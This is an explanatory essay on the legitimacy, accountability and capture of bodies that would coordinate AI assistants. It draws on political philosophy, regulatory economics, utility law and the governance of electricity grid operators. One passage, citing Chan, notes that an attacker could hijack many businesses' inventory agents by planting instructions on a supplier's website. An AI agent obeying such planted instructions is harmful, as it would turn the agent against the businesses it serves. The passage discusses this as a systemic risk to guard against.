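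### Helping people act on their own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on what it does for the person who obeys. As Hershovitz explains it, a party has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directions than by deciding for herself. A doctor can have authority over which medicine a patient takes, because the patient wants to recover and the doctor knows more about which medicine will help.

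Raz's account has two further parts. Directions should rest on reasons that already apply to the people receiving them, and a direction replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The second part matters for assistants because an assistant that treats "take road A today" as one consideration among many will weigh it against a saving of 29 minutes and take road B.

On this view, authority varies from person to person. The doctor may have none over a colleague who knows the illness better, and a traffic operator might have authority over a visitor but not over a taxi driver who knows every back street. *The Service Conception* sets out Raz's further condition for authority, that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. For example, many people would let an operator choose their route, but fewer would let it choose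 who they have dinner with.

The usual objection is that political authority needs a special bond between the ruler and the ruled, such as consent or membership of a community. A stranger with excellent traffic data might give better directions than anyone else, but nobody asked him to take charge. Raz responds to this criticism in *The Problem of Authority*, where he adjusts parts of his account but continues to defend it. Hershovitz argues that the account fails as a test for democratic governments.

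The driver without an assistant would save 29.4 minutes by sneaking onto road B, as would any extra driver. If a short trip is her only reason, she does worse by obeying, and the rule-setter has no authority over her. But the reasons that apply to her may include other people's time, and the drivers already on B would lose a total of 30 minutes. If everyone's minutes count equally, obeying is better, but by only 36 seconds.

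That calculation shows that a 51st car shouldn't be on road B, but not why she should be the one to stay off it every day while members take turns.

### Fair procedure

Reasonable people disagree about who should stay off road B, and no traffic expert can settle the question. The argument from procedure starts from this disagreement and the premise that everyone's interests count equally. If the decision-makers hear everyone affected, give their reasons, apply the rule evenly and can be made to reconsider, even the losers have grounds to accept the result. Within a country, elections are meant to provide those grounds.

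Somebody must decide who takes part before the procedure can begin. If only members of the road scheme vote, the driver without an assistant has no say. If all drivers vote, she has a say, but the members can still outvote her group by 90 to 10 and keep the fast road for themselves. So besides a vote, she needs a limit on what the majority may do to her, or at least someone who has to answer her objections.

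In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a model that gives a say to people an AI agent harms as well as those it benefits. Verified people spend a special currency for or against letting the agent run. To measure the support on each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, which favors many small contributors over one large one. Five supporters who spend 4 units each, or 20 in total, score 100, while one objector who spends 36 units scores 36.

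This protects the many against a wealthy few, but it can disadvantage a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose the drivers used the mechanism to decide who may use road B, and 90 members spent 1 unit each to reserve the road. They would score 8,100. The ten drivers without assistants would have to spend 81 units each to match them. If the mechanism added up the units instead, 9 each would be enough.

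Chandra and colleagues also leave open the problem of an AI agent manipulating the people who vote on it. This gap is serious for personal assistants, which talk to their users every day and may be their main source of information about a rule.

### Bodies that no electorate chose

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the WTO and the IMF, which make rules for people who never elected them. They don't ask these bodies to give everyone in the world an equal say, because no global political structure exists through which people could exercise it. Users of AI assistants don't form a single electorate either, and a coordination scheme may cover several countries.

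Their standard has three parts. The first is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. This consent is normally necessary but never enough, partly because officials make many decisions that no voter or parliament sees. For a road scheme, continuing consent would mean an elected government could still withdraw its approval.

The second part concerns what the body does. It must not persist in serious injustice, which Buchanan and Keohane take to mean, at a minimum, violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and it must broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. Even if a body provides such benefits, a feasible alternative that does much better counts against it. A road scheme that cuts everyone's journey to 45 minutes saves 15 minutes compared with no coordination. But five equal providers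 acting separately would already cut it to 51.7 minutes, so in that market the scheme saves less than 7 minutes more.

The third part, on information, requires the body to justify its main policies in public and let outsiders check what it says. Outsiders must also be able to dispute who gets to judge the body and by what standards. They often can't tell whether it is doing its job, but they can see whether it hides the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare a body that does so to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

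The tests in the second part are matters of degree, so the standard can't be used to simply pass or fail a body. It has no rule for choosing between an efficient body that explains little and an open one that works less well. It was also written for bodies that governments create, so applying it to a private company means extending it. Keohane later adapted it for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public.

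The driver without an assistant does better here than under consent. Buchanan and Keohane worry that democratic governments neglect foreigners, and a scheme run for its members could neglect her in the same way. They propose that independent groups and legislatures keep watch from outside. A motorists' association, for example, could find out how often road B is half empty and take up her case. But they don't require that everyone affected take part, so she may have no vote, and she gets an advocate only if some group takes an interest.

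### Answering for decisions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a particular person or body, which he calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and whoever is answering may face consequences. People often use "accountable" more loosely, to mean little more than open or well run.

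A description of an accountability relationship has to say who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Suppose a driver says the road operator recorded her as having had a turn on road B when she hadn't. The operator answers to an independent adjudicator for the accuracy of its records, and if this one is wrong, it must give her the turn. If any of the four details is missing, she may get only an apology.

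Several things that a road operator might call accountability fall short of this.

| What the operator does | Is it accountability? |
|---|---|
| Posts each morning's split on its website | No, because nobody in particular can question it |
| Asks for users' views before changing a rule | No, because it has not yet done anything to answer for |
| Explains its errors to an ombudsman, whose findings can lead a regulator to fine it | Yes, even though the ombudsman can't impose the fine |
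| Reports to its largest customer, which can cancel the contract | Yes, but only to that customer |

Bodies are commonly accountable to only some of the people they affect. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. More accountability of that kind can make a body serve everyone else worse.

It can also be hard to tell who should answer for a mistake, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If an assistant takes road B on the wrong day, its provider may blame the operator's message and the operator may blame the rule. Within one organisation, the simplest solution is to hold it responsible as a whole, so that outsiders don't have to trace the mistake to one employee. When several organisations are involved, the rules have to name one that answers to the user and leave it to recover the cost from the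 others.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people discipline an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Voice includes voting and going to court. Exit is usually less trouble if there is somewhere else to go, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. The people who care most about quality are also often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

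Exit works well for an assistant that recommends restaurants, because users who get bad meals switch to another assistant. It works badly for the road scheme, because the demands that make the scheme work would also drive people to leave. An operator that tried to win them back by asking less of them would make the traffic worse.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, contrasts markets with politics. Travellers choose between train and plane one trip at a time, and people who never travel have no part in the choice. A political decision, such as which of the two to subsidise, binds everyone at once, including people who know little about it and have no reason to learn more. An allocation rule for a road is closer to a political decision. Drivers can't each choose their own rule, so those who dislike the shared one need some say in it.

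The threat of criticism can have an effect even when few people act on it. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands publish their reports online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents used the detailed reports to switch schools or complain, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

Exit also gives some parties much more power than it gives others. The operator of a road scheme may not notice when one user leaves, but if a provider with 60% of users threatens to leave, the operator will probably ask what the provider wants. A driver without an assistant can't threaten to leave because she never joined.

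### Two dollars each

Capture is a rule-setter's steady shift away from the people it should serve and towards an organised interest. Most accounts of it go back to Stigler's article, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it mainly benefits them. One of the things they want most is to keep out new rivals.

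Suppose a rule-setter lets assistants reach booking systems only through eight certified firms. Without new competitors, each firm makes an extra $50 million a year, while 300 million users each pay $2 more in fees. The firms gain $400 million and the users lose $600 million, for a net loss of $200 million.

No single user has a reason to fight the rule. If reading it takes ten minutes and her time is worth $15 an hour, finding out about the loss takes $2.50 worth of her time, which is more than the loss itself. Even if she finds out, the free-rider problem arises again, this time among the people who need protection. If a campaign to overturn the rule would cost $20 million, less than 7 cents from every user would pay for it, but her own 7 cents would make no difference to whether it succeeded.

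The firms hardly have that problem. Any one of them could spend $20 million campaigning to keep the rule and still be $30 million better off, even if the other seven paid nothing. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took the idea that small groups of producers organise more easily than consumers from the economist Mancur Olson.

Electing the rule-setter may not do much to prevent capture. Stigler observes that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit from each refusal gain too little to become dependable supporters.

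The outcome can change if the losers are few and organised. If the same $600 million fell on 20 restaurant groups, each would lose $30 million and would hire lawyers. Stigler found a hint of this in the licensing of vets, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers. American states with more livestock relative to their rural population introduced licensing later. But most of the effects he estimated across eleven occupations were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

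AI assistants could in principle help the 300 million. Stigler expected this kind of neglect to shrink as information became easier to get. An assistant can read a rule in seconds and tell its user about the $2, but the company that built the assistant may be one of the eight firms.

### What counts as proof

Stigler's "as a rule" claimed too much, as ProMarket acknowledges in an otherwise admiring retrospective. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so finding a winner doesn't show that the winner bent the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Before using the word, they want three things:

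1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In the example of the eight firms, the figures show that the firms had a motive and that the result was harmful, but not that the firms did anything to bring it about. The rule-setter may have limited the number of firms because it was worried about fraud and misjudged the harm the limit would do. An accusation of capture would need more evidence, such as a draft of the rule that the firms wrote, or a threat to withdraw if the rule-setter let in a ninth.

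Whether a policy has been captured can depend entirely on how the public interest is defined. Suppose a provider that serves half of all drivers persuades the road operator to send its users down road B every morning. Their trips take 30 minutes, while everyone else's take 60. The average is 45 minutes, the same as if the two groups took turns on road B. If the public interest means the shortest average trip, there is no capture, because policy hasn't moved away from it. But if the public interest includes equal turns, the provider has taken the whole benefit of the scheme for its own users.

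New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this test exceptionally demanding because the public interest is hard to define. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation before the 1980s is the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but they find the proof incomplete even there. That caution makes sense before accusing a particular body of capture, but someone designing a new body can reasonably take precautions on much weaker evidence, such as the existence of a small group with a lot to gain.

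Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still does better with the captured rule than with none, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. If the provider keeps road B for its users, the capture would be weak, at least for anyone who values equal turns, because no driver's trip takes longer than it would with no scheme. Restoring the turns would be a better remedy than abolishing the scheme, which would make half the drivers worse off and help nobody.

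An industry can also capture a rule-setter to get weaker rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. For instance, if providers persuaded a rule-setter to raise a limit on booking queries from 20 an hour to 200, the damage would be harder to spot than a new fee, because users would see only that no restaurant tables were available.

### A conflict of interest from the start

Capture turns a body away from the people it was supposed to serve, because someone with a duty to the public stops carrying it out. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture both when officials slowly come to share an industry's views and when the industry gets the law written in its favour before the body opens.

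A company that runs a booking system and also sells its own assistant answers to its shareholders from the start. If it gives its own assistant the first pick of tables, this differs from the capture of a public body, because no outsider had to influence the company and it has no earlier public purpose to restore.

A conflict of interest usually shows in who owns a body and how it makes money, which anyone can check before the body has made any rules, whereas capture shows in how its decisions change over time. Publishing officials' meetings with firms and paying someone to represent users can help against capture, because the people losing $2 each then have someone whose job is to notice. Neither measure removes a company's reason to favour its own product. Removing that reason requires somebody else to write the rule, or the company to give up one of the two businesses.

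A body with a conflict of interest can still set good rules. The provider with 60% of drivers coordinated its users for its own benefit, which shortened their trips and shortened other drivers' trips even more. But the provider's interest matched the public's only up to a point, and beyond that point the provider would decide what to do.

### Five questions for every candidate

Utilities, nonprofits, consortia and platforms have different weaknesses, but the same five questions can be put to each of them.

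1. Where does its authority come from? A law, a contract and a charter each give a body some claim to make rules, though only over certain people. A large market share gives it power.
2. Who has a vote? This means a vote on the rules themselves, since a seat on an advisory panel is only a chance to be heard. If only paying members vote, somebody else has to speak for the driver without an assistant.
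3. Who can challenge a decision? There should be a named forum that can demand reasons and impose a consequence, and an ordinary user should be able to afford to go to it.
4. Who can leave, and what would it cost them? The answer may be very different for a user and for a provider with millions of users.
5. Who could capture it? The likeliest candidates are small groups with a lot to gain from a slight change in the rules, especially if the body depends on them for money, data or staff.

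## Regulated public utilities

When railways, telephones and electricity grids became too important to leave entirely to their owners, many governments turned them into regulated public utilities. Some operators were city departments and others were private companies. Both had to serve everyone in their area who asked, treat similar customers alike, and charge only what a public commission had approved.

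A coordination system for AI assistants could run on the same terms. The operator of the two-road scheme couldn't turn away a small company's assistant or give a big provider's users extra mornings on road B. The operator could still treat users differently for a good reason, because the law forbids only undue discrimination. An electricity company may charge a factory less per unit than a house if the factory costs less to supply, but it may not charge one factory more than an identical one next door.

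This goes further than most regulation. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues describe it as public control over basic business decisions: which services a company offers, whom it serves and what it charges. According to Sitaraman, American law never made the duty to serve absolute and has long had procedures for excluding people. A coordination utility could therefore cut off an assistant that kept making phantom bookings, but only by following rules that a regulator could check. Resy, by contrast, blocked the Israeli investor under rules it had set itself.

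Another utility rule keeps a company out of businesses that depend on its network. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. A similar rule could bar the operator of a coordination system from selling its own assistant. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that such bans are easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because an inspector only has to check which businesses the company is in.

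### What users pay

For a private utility, the commission usually works out how much the company may collect from its customers each year:

revenue = operating costs + allowed return × capital

Operating costs include wages, taxes and wear on equipment. Capital is the money investors still have invested in the system. The commission tries to set a return just high enough to keep them investing. Suppose a coordination utility has operating costs of $30 million, capital of $200 million and an allowed return of 9%. It may collect $48 million, or $6 from each of 8 million users.

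In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson found that this arrangement can give a company a reason to build too much. The company earns a return on its capital but only recovers its operating costs. If the allowed return is higher than investors need, every extra dollar of capital brings extra profit.

For example, suppose investors need only a 7% return, and the utility can either rent computers or build a data centre. The data centre's running costs include replacing worn-out equipment, so its capital stays at $100 million.

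| | Rent | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs per year | $20m | $15m |
| Capital | none | $100m |
| What users pay, with a 9% return | $20m | $24m |
| Real cost, with a 7% return | $20m | $22m |
| Extra profit | none | $2m |

Building wastes $2 million a year, but the company prefers it. Users pay for the waste and the extra profit.

A commission could remove the incentive by allowing exactly 7%, but it can only estimate what investors need, and if its estimate is too low, they will stop investing. It can also refuse to count the wasteful purchases it detects. Economists tested the theory on American electricity companies in the 1970s and got conflicting results.

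Coordination is mostly software, so a company that only provided coordination would have little to overbuild. The risk of overbuilding is greater if the operator also owns the roads. It would earn a return on widening road B but none on persuading half its users to take road A, even though persuading them is much cheaper.

### One coordinator or several

The case for making coordination a utility has three premises: one coordinator is cheaper or better than several, users can't do without it, and competition won't constrain it. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (Rahman, 2018) uses a similar test of scale, necessity and vulnerability.

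Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2026) objects that nearly all software fits this definition, because it is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to supply to one more user. Video games fit it, for example, but nobody wants a single regulated company to make them all. McNish would regulate a natural monopoly only if customers also have little use for variety, the monopoly can operate separately from competitive businesses, it has lasted a while, and regulation serves a compelling social purpose.

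For interface rules, one standard is clearly better than several. If 20 assistants each need a separate connection to each of 1,000 restaurants, that makes 20,000 connections. With a common format, each assistant and each restaurant builds one, which makes 1,020. But a common format doesn't require a single operator. McNish gives the example of American telephone companies, which compete even though a Verizon customer can easily call an AT&T customer.

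The case for a single coordinator is stronger for allocation rules. Suppose two operators each control six of the twelve seats at Sun Moon Studio. If nine people ask one operator for a seat and three ask the other, three people go without while three seats stay empty. The operators could avoid this by sharing a list of free seats, but whoever kept the list would then be the coordinator.

A single coordinator may add little on the roads, since two equal providers acting separately already cut the average to 46.7 minutes, compared with 45 under a single coordinator. Neither example justifies putting one body in charge of both Oakland's restaurants and San Francisco's roads. McNish recommends looking for natural monopolies among particular assets and services rather than whole companies.

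### What people can't do without

A user whose assistant can't use the common format can still book by hand, and ordering a ride by hand takes less than a minute. So interface rules aren't essential to most users yet, but they might become essential if restaurants took bookings only from assistants.

Whether this premise holds for allocation rules depends on what the operator is allocating. People have to get to work and can't build their own roads. They also need electricity, and those with electric cars need somewhere to charge them. Nobody needs a table at a particular restaurant. The premise therefore supports a utility for roads and power but not for restaurant bookings.

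### Whether competition helps

Competition can discipline an interface fairly well. A restaurant can accept two message formats at once, so a badly run format will lose users to the other. The main risk is that a powerful company will refuse to connect with its rivals, and a government can deal with that without setting up a monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman point to rules that required American telephone companies to connect to each other and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched.

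In the road example, competition can make everyone's drive longer. Suppose two operators each have half the drivers and send their members down road B every other morning, so everyone averages 45 minutes. One operator then starts promising its members road B four mornings in five. Its members' average falls to 43.2 minutes, while the other operator's members now average 49.5. They will start to switch unless their operator makes the same promise, and once it does, everyone averages 50.4 minutes. Either operator can then win members by promising still more mornings on road B, until everyone takes it every morning and the drive takes 60 minutes.

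A single rule-setter therefore has to hold both operators to the same rule, but this doesn't necessarily require a single operator. A commission could fix everyone's share of mornings on road B and let the operators compete on price and service.

Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about the cloud computing on which AI assistants run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it, and all three have reasons to favour their own products. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest treating cloud computing as a utility and separating it from the businesses that depend on it. Concentration may be less stable in AI models. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, surprised large American companies by matching or beating their performance with a fraction of their resources.

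Narechania and Sitaraman also disagree with McNish about timing. McNish would wait until a monopoly has proved durable, because governments have often been wrong about which markets are natural monopolies. American airlines and trucking worked better after deregulation, but reformers misjudged which parts of the telephone and electricity industries could be competitive. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves, after which it may be too late to restore competition.

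McNish has the better argument about message formats for assistants, which are so new that a regulator could easily lock in a bad one. Roads are different because their capacity is limited whatever happens to the technology, and a government that owns them already has to decide who may use them.

### What companies will build anyway

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of what AI agents need. His reason is that people are more likely to use an assistant if they can limit its spending, undo its mistakes and have it deal with other assistants, so companies will want to provide these features. Websites will also want to tell useful assistants from malicious ones. Chan adds that existing standards bodies can help make the systems compatible, and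 that Google had already built a protocol for agents to communicate.

Chan finds only one gap that clearly requires government action. If an assistant needs to present its user's official ID, a government has to provide a way to check that the ID is real. Otherwise he mostly recommends monitoring. For example, consumer protection agencies could test whether users can control new assistants and whether websites treat them all fairly.

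He concedes that companies may neglect security, favour certain agents, or make their systems incompatible to keep customers from leaving. When he wrote, it wasn't clear whether favouritism would arise. A monitor would now want to look at arrangements like Meta's with British retailers for its assistant Muse, though a smoother connection for one assistant needn't mean worse service for the rest.

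His biggest concession concerns systemic risk, meaning failures that spread across many users or companies. If several businesses use the same AI agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of their agents at once by planting instructions on a supplier's website. Companies could guard against this by pooling information about how agents behave and agreeing on an emergency stop. But customers rarely choose an assistant because it makes the whole system safer, so companies have less reason to pay for such measures. In finance, American regulators standardised trading halts only after the 1987 crash, and the council that monitors systemic risk was created after the 2008 crisis.

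Chan's argument is convincing for interface rules, where a company that follows a common format also helps its own users. He doesn't discuss allocation, where the same reasoning counts against his argument because a small provider has little to gain from sending its users down road A.

He also warns that governments may lack the skill to build these systems, that lobbyists may spoil them, and that users may avoid them because they fear surveillance or censorship. A good economic case for a utility doesn't remove these problems.

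### Answering to a commission

A utility's authority comes from a law, so it covers everyone in the commission's territory, including the driver who has no assistant and never agreed to the rules. But that authority ends at the border. A city or state commission is well placed to regulate its own roads, whereas many commissions would have to agree on a message format that assistants use in a hundred countries.

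Users vote for the politicians who appoint the commissioners, or in some American states for the commissioners themselves, but they don't vote on the rules. Rahman wants the bodies that oversee essential services to be more democratic than this.

Users can object, though, and the commission has to answer them. Suppose it wants to introduce alternate mornings on road B. Under the usual procedure for American federal agencies, it publishes a draft that anyone can comment on, including the driver without an assistant. When the commission issues the final rule, it has to give its reasons and respond to the important objections. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down if the commission exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or gave reasons that don't fit the evidence. State commissions have similar procedures, and they often set a utility's charges at hearings that resemble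 a trial.

Judicial review makes the commission answer to a court, which can penalize it by canceling the rule. But the court won't consider whether a lottery would have been fairer, so judicial review protects people better against careless rules than against unfair ones. It can also take years, so it doesn't help someone who has just missed a hospital appointment because the operator sent her down the wrong road. Users would need a quick, cheap complaints service for daily mistakes.

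Narechania and Sitaraman consider agencies more democratic than courts because agencies take public comments and respond to elections. But the regulated companies also comment, and they can afford lawyers to do it. Many American states therefore pay an office to represent household customers, who would otherwise have to spend, say, $2.50 worth of their own time to fight a $2 charge.

If the operator is a monopoly, a dissatisfied user can't switch to another. In return, the operator has a duty to serve, so it can't easily refuse her. For the driver without an assistant, that duty may be worth more than a vote. The commission could require the operator to give her a turn on road B like everyone else and to let her claim it by phone. Whether assistants should have a duty to join is a separate question.

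### Sixty million dollars in Ohio

A private utility's profits depend on a small number of officials, which gives it a strong motive to influence them. In 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted funding a $60 million bribery scheme, according to Associated Press' *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026). The money helped Larry Householder elect his allies and become speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives. In 2019 he pushed through House Bill 6, a bailout worth about $1 billion for two nuclear plants affiliated with FirstEnergy, and then used a dirty-tricks campaign to defend it from a citizens' referendum.

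FirstEnergy paid $230 million to settle the federal charges, as WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026) reports. A jury convicted Householder and the lobbyist Matt Borges of racketeering in 2023. Householder got 20 years in prison and Borges got five. The US Supreme Court let both convictions stand in April 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026), and Householder's lawyer said he would seek a presidential pardon.

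The courts haven't yet settled whether the company also bribed its regulator. FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of Ohio's utility commission. Prosecutors say Chuck Jones, then the chief executive, and Michael Dowling, a senior vice president, paid him for help with House Bill 6 and for other favours. All three men pleaded not guilty, and Randazzo died in 2024. Lawyers for Jones and Dowling say the payment was a legal settlement meant for Randazzo's clients and that he stole it.

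The jury in the executives' first trial split 10 to 2 in March 2026 and did not reach a verdict. A grand jury indicted them again in June, and the new trial is set for January, according to WVXU's *House Bill 6 bribery case is driving this year's Ohio AG race* (2026). Ohio's next attorney general will decide whether to go ahead. John Kulewicz, who supports a January trial, won the election for that office in November, according to WHIO-TV's *Interim Attorney General reacts to election of John Kulewicz* (2026).

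FirstEnergy's admission is unusually good evidence that the legislature was captured, and it is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for before calling something capture. The evidence about the commission is still in dispute.

In a similar case in Illinois, a jury in 2023 convicted four people of bribing the speaker of the state's House on behalf of the electricity company ComEd. According to CBS News' *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026), an appeals court has since overturned the convictions of the two lead defendants as flawed, though it called the evidence against them "significant and compelling". In August 2026, prosecutors hadn't decided whether to try them again.

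Public comment and reasoned decisions would have done little to prevent House Bill 6, because they restrain a commission and FirstEnergy got what it wanted from the legislature. A coordination utility could do the same, for instance by lobbying for a law that required every city to buy its road sensors, on which it would earn a return.

### Politicians and travel records

Public ownership removes the shareholders and with them this motive for bribery. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier argues for government-funded AI models, run by a transparent and accountable agency, that would compete with private ones. A city could run a coordination system on the same principle, but its operator would answer to politicians, who have their own interests.

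Politicians can also have a lot of power over a commission that regulates a private company. Kowalski explains in *The GOP lost its iron grip on Ohio* that Ohio's governor can replace the chair of the utility commission at any time. This lets a new governor remove a chair who has grown too close to the industry, but a governor could just as easily remove one who had refused to do a favour. In a road scheme, the favour might be extra mornings on road B for the districts that voted for the mayor. Fixed terms would make it harder to remove commissioners for refusing, but they would also protect a captured commissioner from the voters.

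Surveillance may worry users more. A coordination system could record where people drove, when they charged their cars and whom they met for dinner. Issuing IDs to assistants is the task Chan most clearly assigns to government, but if every assistant had to present one, officials could link these records across services.

How much an operator needs to know depends partly on the allocation rule. If drivers take alternate mornings, the operator needs to know only whose turn it is and whether a car on road B belongs there, and it can delete the trip afterwards. To give urgent trips priority, it has to know why someone is travelling, and perhaps see proof of a hospital appointment. Residents who don't trust their city's government with that information have a good reason to prefer taking turns, even if some urgent trips then take longer.

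## Independent nonprofit operators

Residents who trust neither a private company nor the city government with their travel records might prefer an organisation that belongs to neither. An independent nonprofit operator is barred from distributing profit to those who control it, and its board is independent of the system's users. Many nonprofits meet only the first condition. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after technical standards for AI agents, is a nonprofit run by its member firms.

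A nonprofit can charge fees, pay good salaries and end the year with a surplus, as long as it puts the surplus back into its work.

### Why people trust nonprofits

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed what *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. He argued that nonprofits do well where customers can't easily tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who donates to famine relief abroad and can't see whether the food arrives. A nonprofit's managers have less to gain from sending less food than promised, because they can't keep the money saved as profit the way a company could.

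Turns on road B are hard to check in the same way. Suppose a daily lottery is meant to give every driver an even chance of road B, but the operator secretly favours one provider, whose users are half of all drivers. The provider's users get road B 60% of the time and everyone else gets it 40%. Over 20 working days, a driver outside the favoured group averages 8 turns instead of 10. But about a quarter of drivers would get 8 turns or fewer in an honest lottery, so she can't tell cheating from bad luck. A company running the lottery could sell that advantage to the provider and pay the proceeds to its shareholders.

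An auditor with everyone's records would catch this quickly. The fifty drivers outside the favoured group should have had about 500 turns in total but had about 400. Users therefore need to trust the operator's motives less if someone independent can inspect the whole log.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) criticizes Hansmann's theory for comparing what nonprofit and company managers gain from cheating, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Even a small gain can tempt a manager who runs little risk. The ban on distributing profit also still allows other rewards, such as a high salary or a later job with a company that benefited from the operator's decisions.

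A nonprofit's board may well face little risk of being held to account, because hardly anyone has the job of watching it. Shareholders watch a company's board because their money is at stake, and voters can remove a mayor. A nonprofit may have no owners or electorate, and its board may choose its own successors. In the United States, a state attorney general can take a nonprofit to court but has many other duties.

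Who appoints the board matters a good deal. American electricity grids are a useful comparison because several operators do similar work under boards chosen in different ways.

### Taking the wires away from the power companies

An electricity grid needs a coordinator because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and each line can carry a limited amount of power. American utilities traditionally owned both the power stations and the lines. Judge Sentelle recounts in *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004) that they could use their control of the lines to favour their own power stations over competitors'. A booking company that also sells an assistant has much the same conflict of interest.

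In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade, responded with Order 888. It required utilities to open their lines to everyone on equal terms and encouraged them to let an independent system operator (ISO) run the lines. FERC considered it crucial that an ISO be independent of the companies trading on the grid, so that the old favouritism wouldn't carry over into its policies, daily operation or how it settled disputes.

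Order 2000, FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), promoted operators that would each cover a whole region. Independence from market participants was one of the four essential characteristics it set for them, according to FindLaw's *Rules Spurring Formation of Regional Transmission Organizations*. FERC (2000) wanted every owner of transmission lines in the country to join, but it kept membership voluntary and offered financial incentives. The utilities it regulated had to provide equal access whether or not they joined. In the western states, the Pathways Initiative Launch Committee's *Phase 1 Straw Proposal* also held that utilities should be able to join a regional organisation but should not have to.

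Voluntary participation is easier to secure in electricity markets than on the road, because a utility that stays out misses the chance to buy cheap power. World Resources Institute's *A New Energy Governance Structure Is Coming to Western U.S. Markets* puts the savings from one western market at more than $8.6 billion by July 2026 for customers of participating utilities.

### California changes its board

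The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is a nonprofit that the state set up under a 1996 law. Its first board had 26 members representing eleven classes of stakeholder, according to CAISO's *United States Court of Appeals Rules in California's Favor* (2004). After turmoil in the state's electricity market in 2000, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the state and CAISO all concluded that the board had to change. FERC wanted seven members picked from a search firm's list of candidates. In January 2001 the legislature instead let the governor appoint five, subject to confirmation by the state Senate.

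That same month, the governor authorised a state department to buy electricity, and it soon became a major customer in CAISO's markets. CAISO's nonprofit status did not stop the governor from choosing its board while his own administration was buying from its markets.

FERC ordered CAISO to replace its board in 2002, but the court threw out the order in 2004. Sentelle explained that Congress had given FERC power over electricity rates and the practices that directly affect them, which did not include choosing a company's directors. If FERC thought CAISO lacked independence, it could stop recognising it as an ISO, but FERC's lawyer told the court that the commission considered this too drastic. A regulator in that position has little power to change a board.

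CAISO then had a search firm and stakeholders help find candidates. State law, which FERC (2005) quoted the following year, still left the final choice to the governor.

This mattered more once CAISO ran markets for utilities in other states, whose residents couldn't vote for California's governor. In 2025 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency and the Northwest's largest electricity provider, announced that it would join a rival market. Many in the region feared at the time that a California-run market would favour California, as California Political Review's *California's electricity market's big week* (2026) reports. Later that year, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 825, which allowed an independent body to take over the regional markets. The new nonprofit, the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE), got its first full board on 30 September 2026.

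A framework that CAISO and ROWE announced on 1 December 2026 would separate the rule-setter from the market operator. ROWE would have sole authority over the regional market rules within its remit, subject to FERC, while CAISO would continue to run the markets. The separation won't be complete, because the two bodies will have joint authority over some rules, according to the ROWE Formation Committee (2026). The framework is still only a concept, and CAISO does not expect fully independent governance before 2028, according to its *ISO announces organizational changes in support of independent markets governance*.

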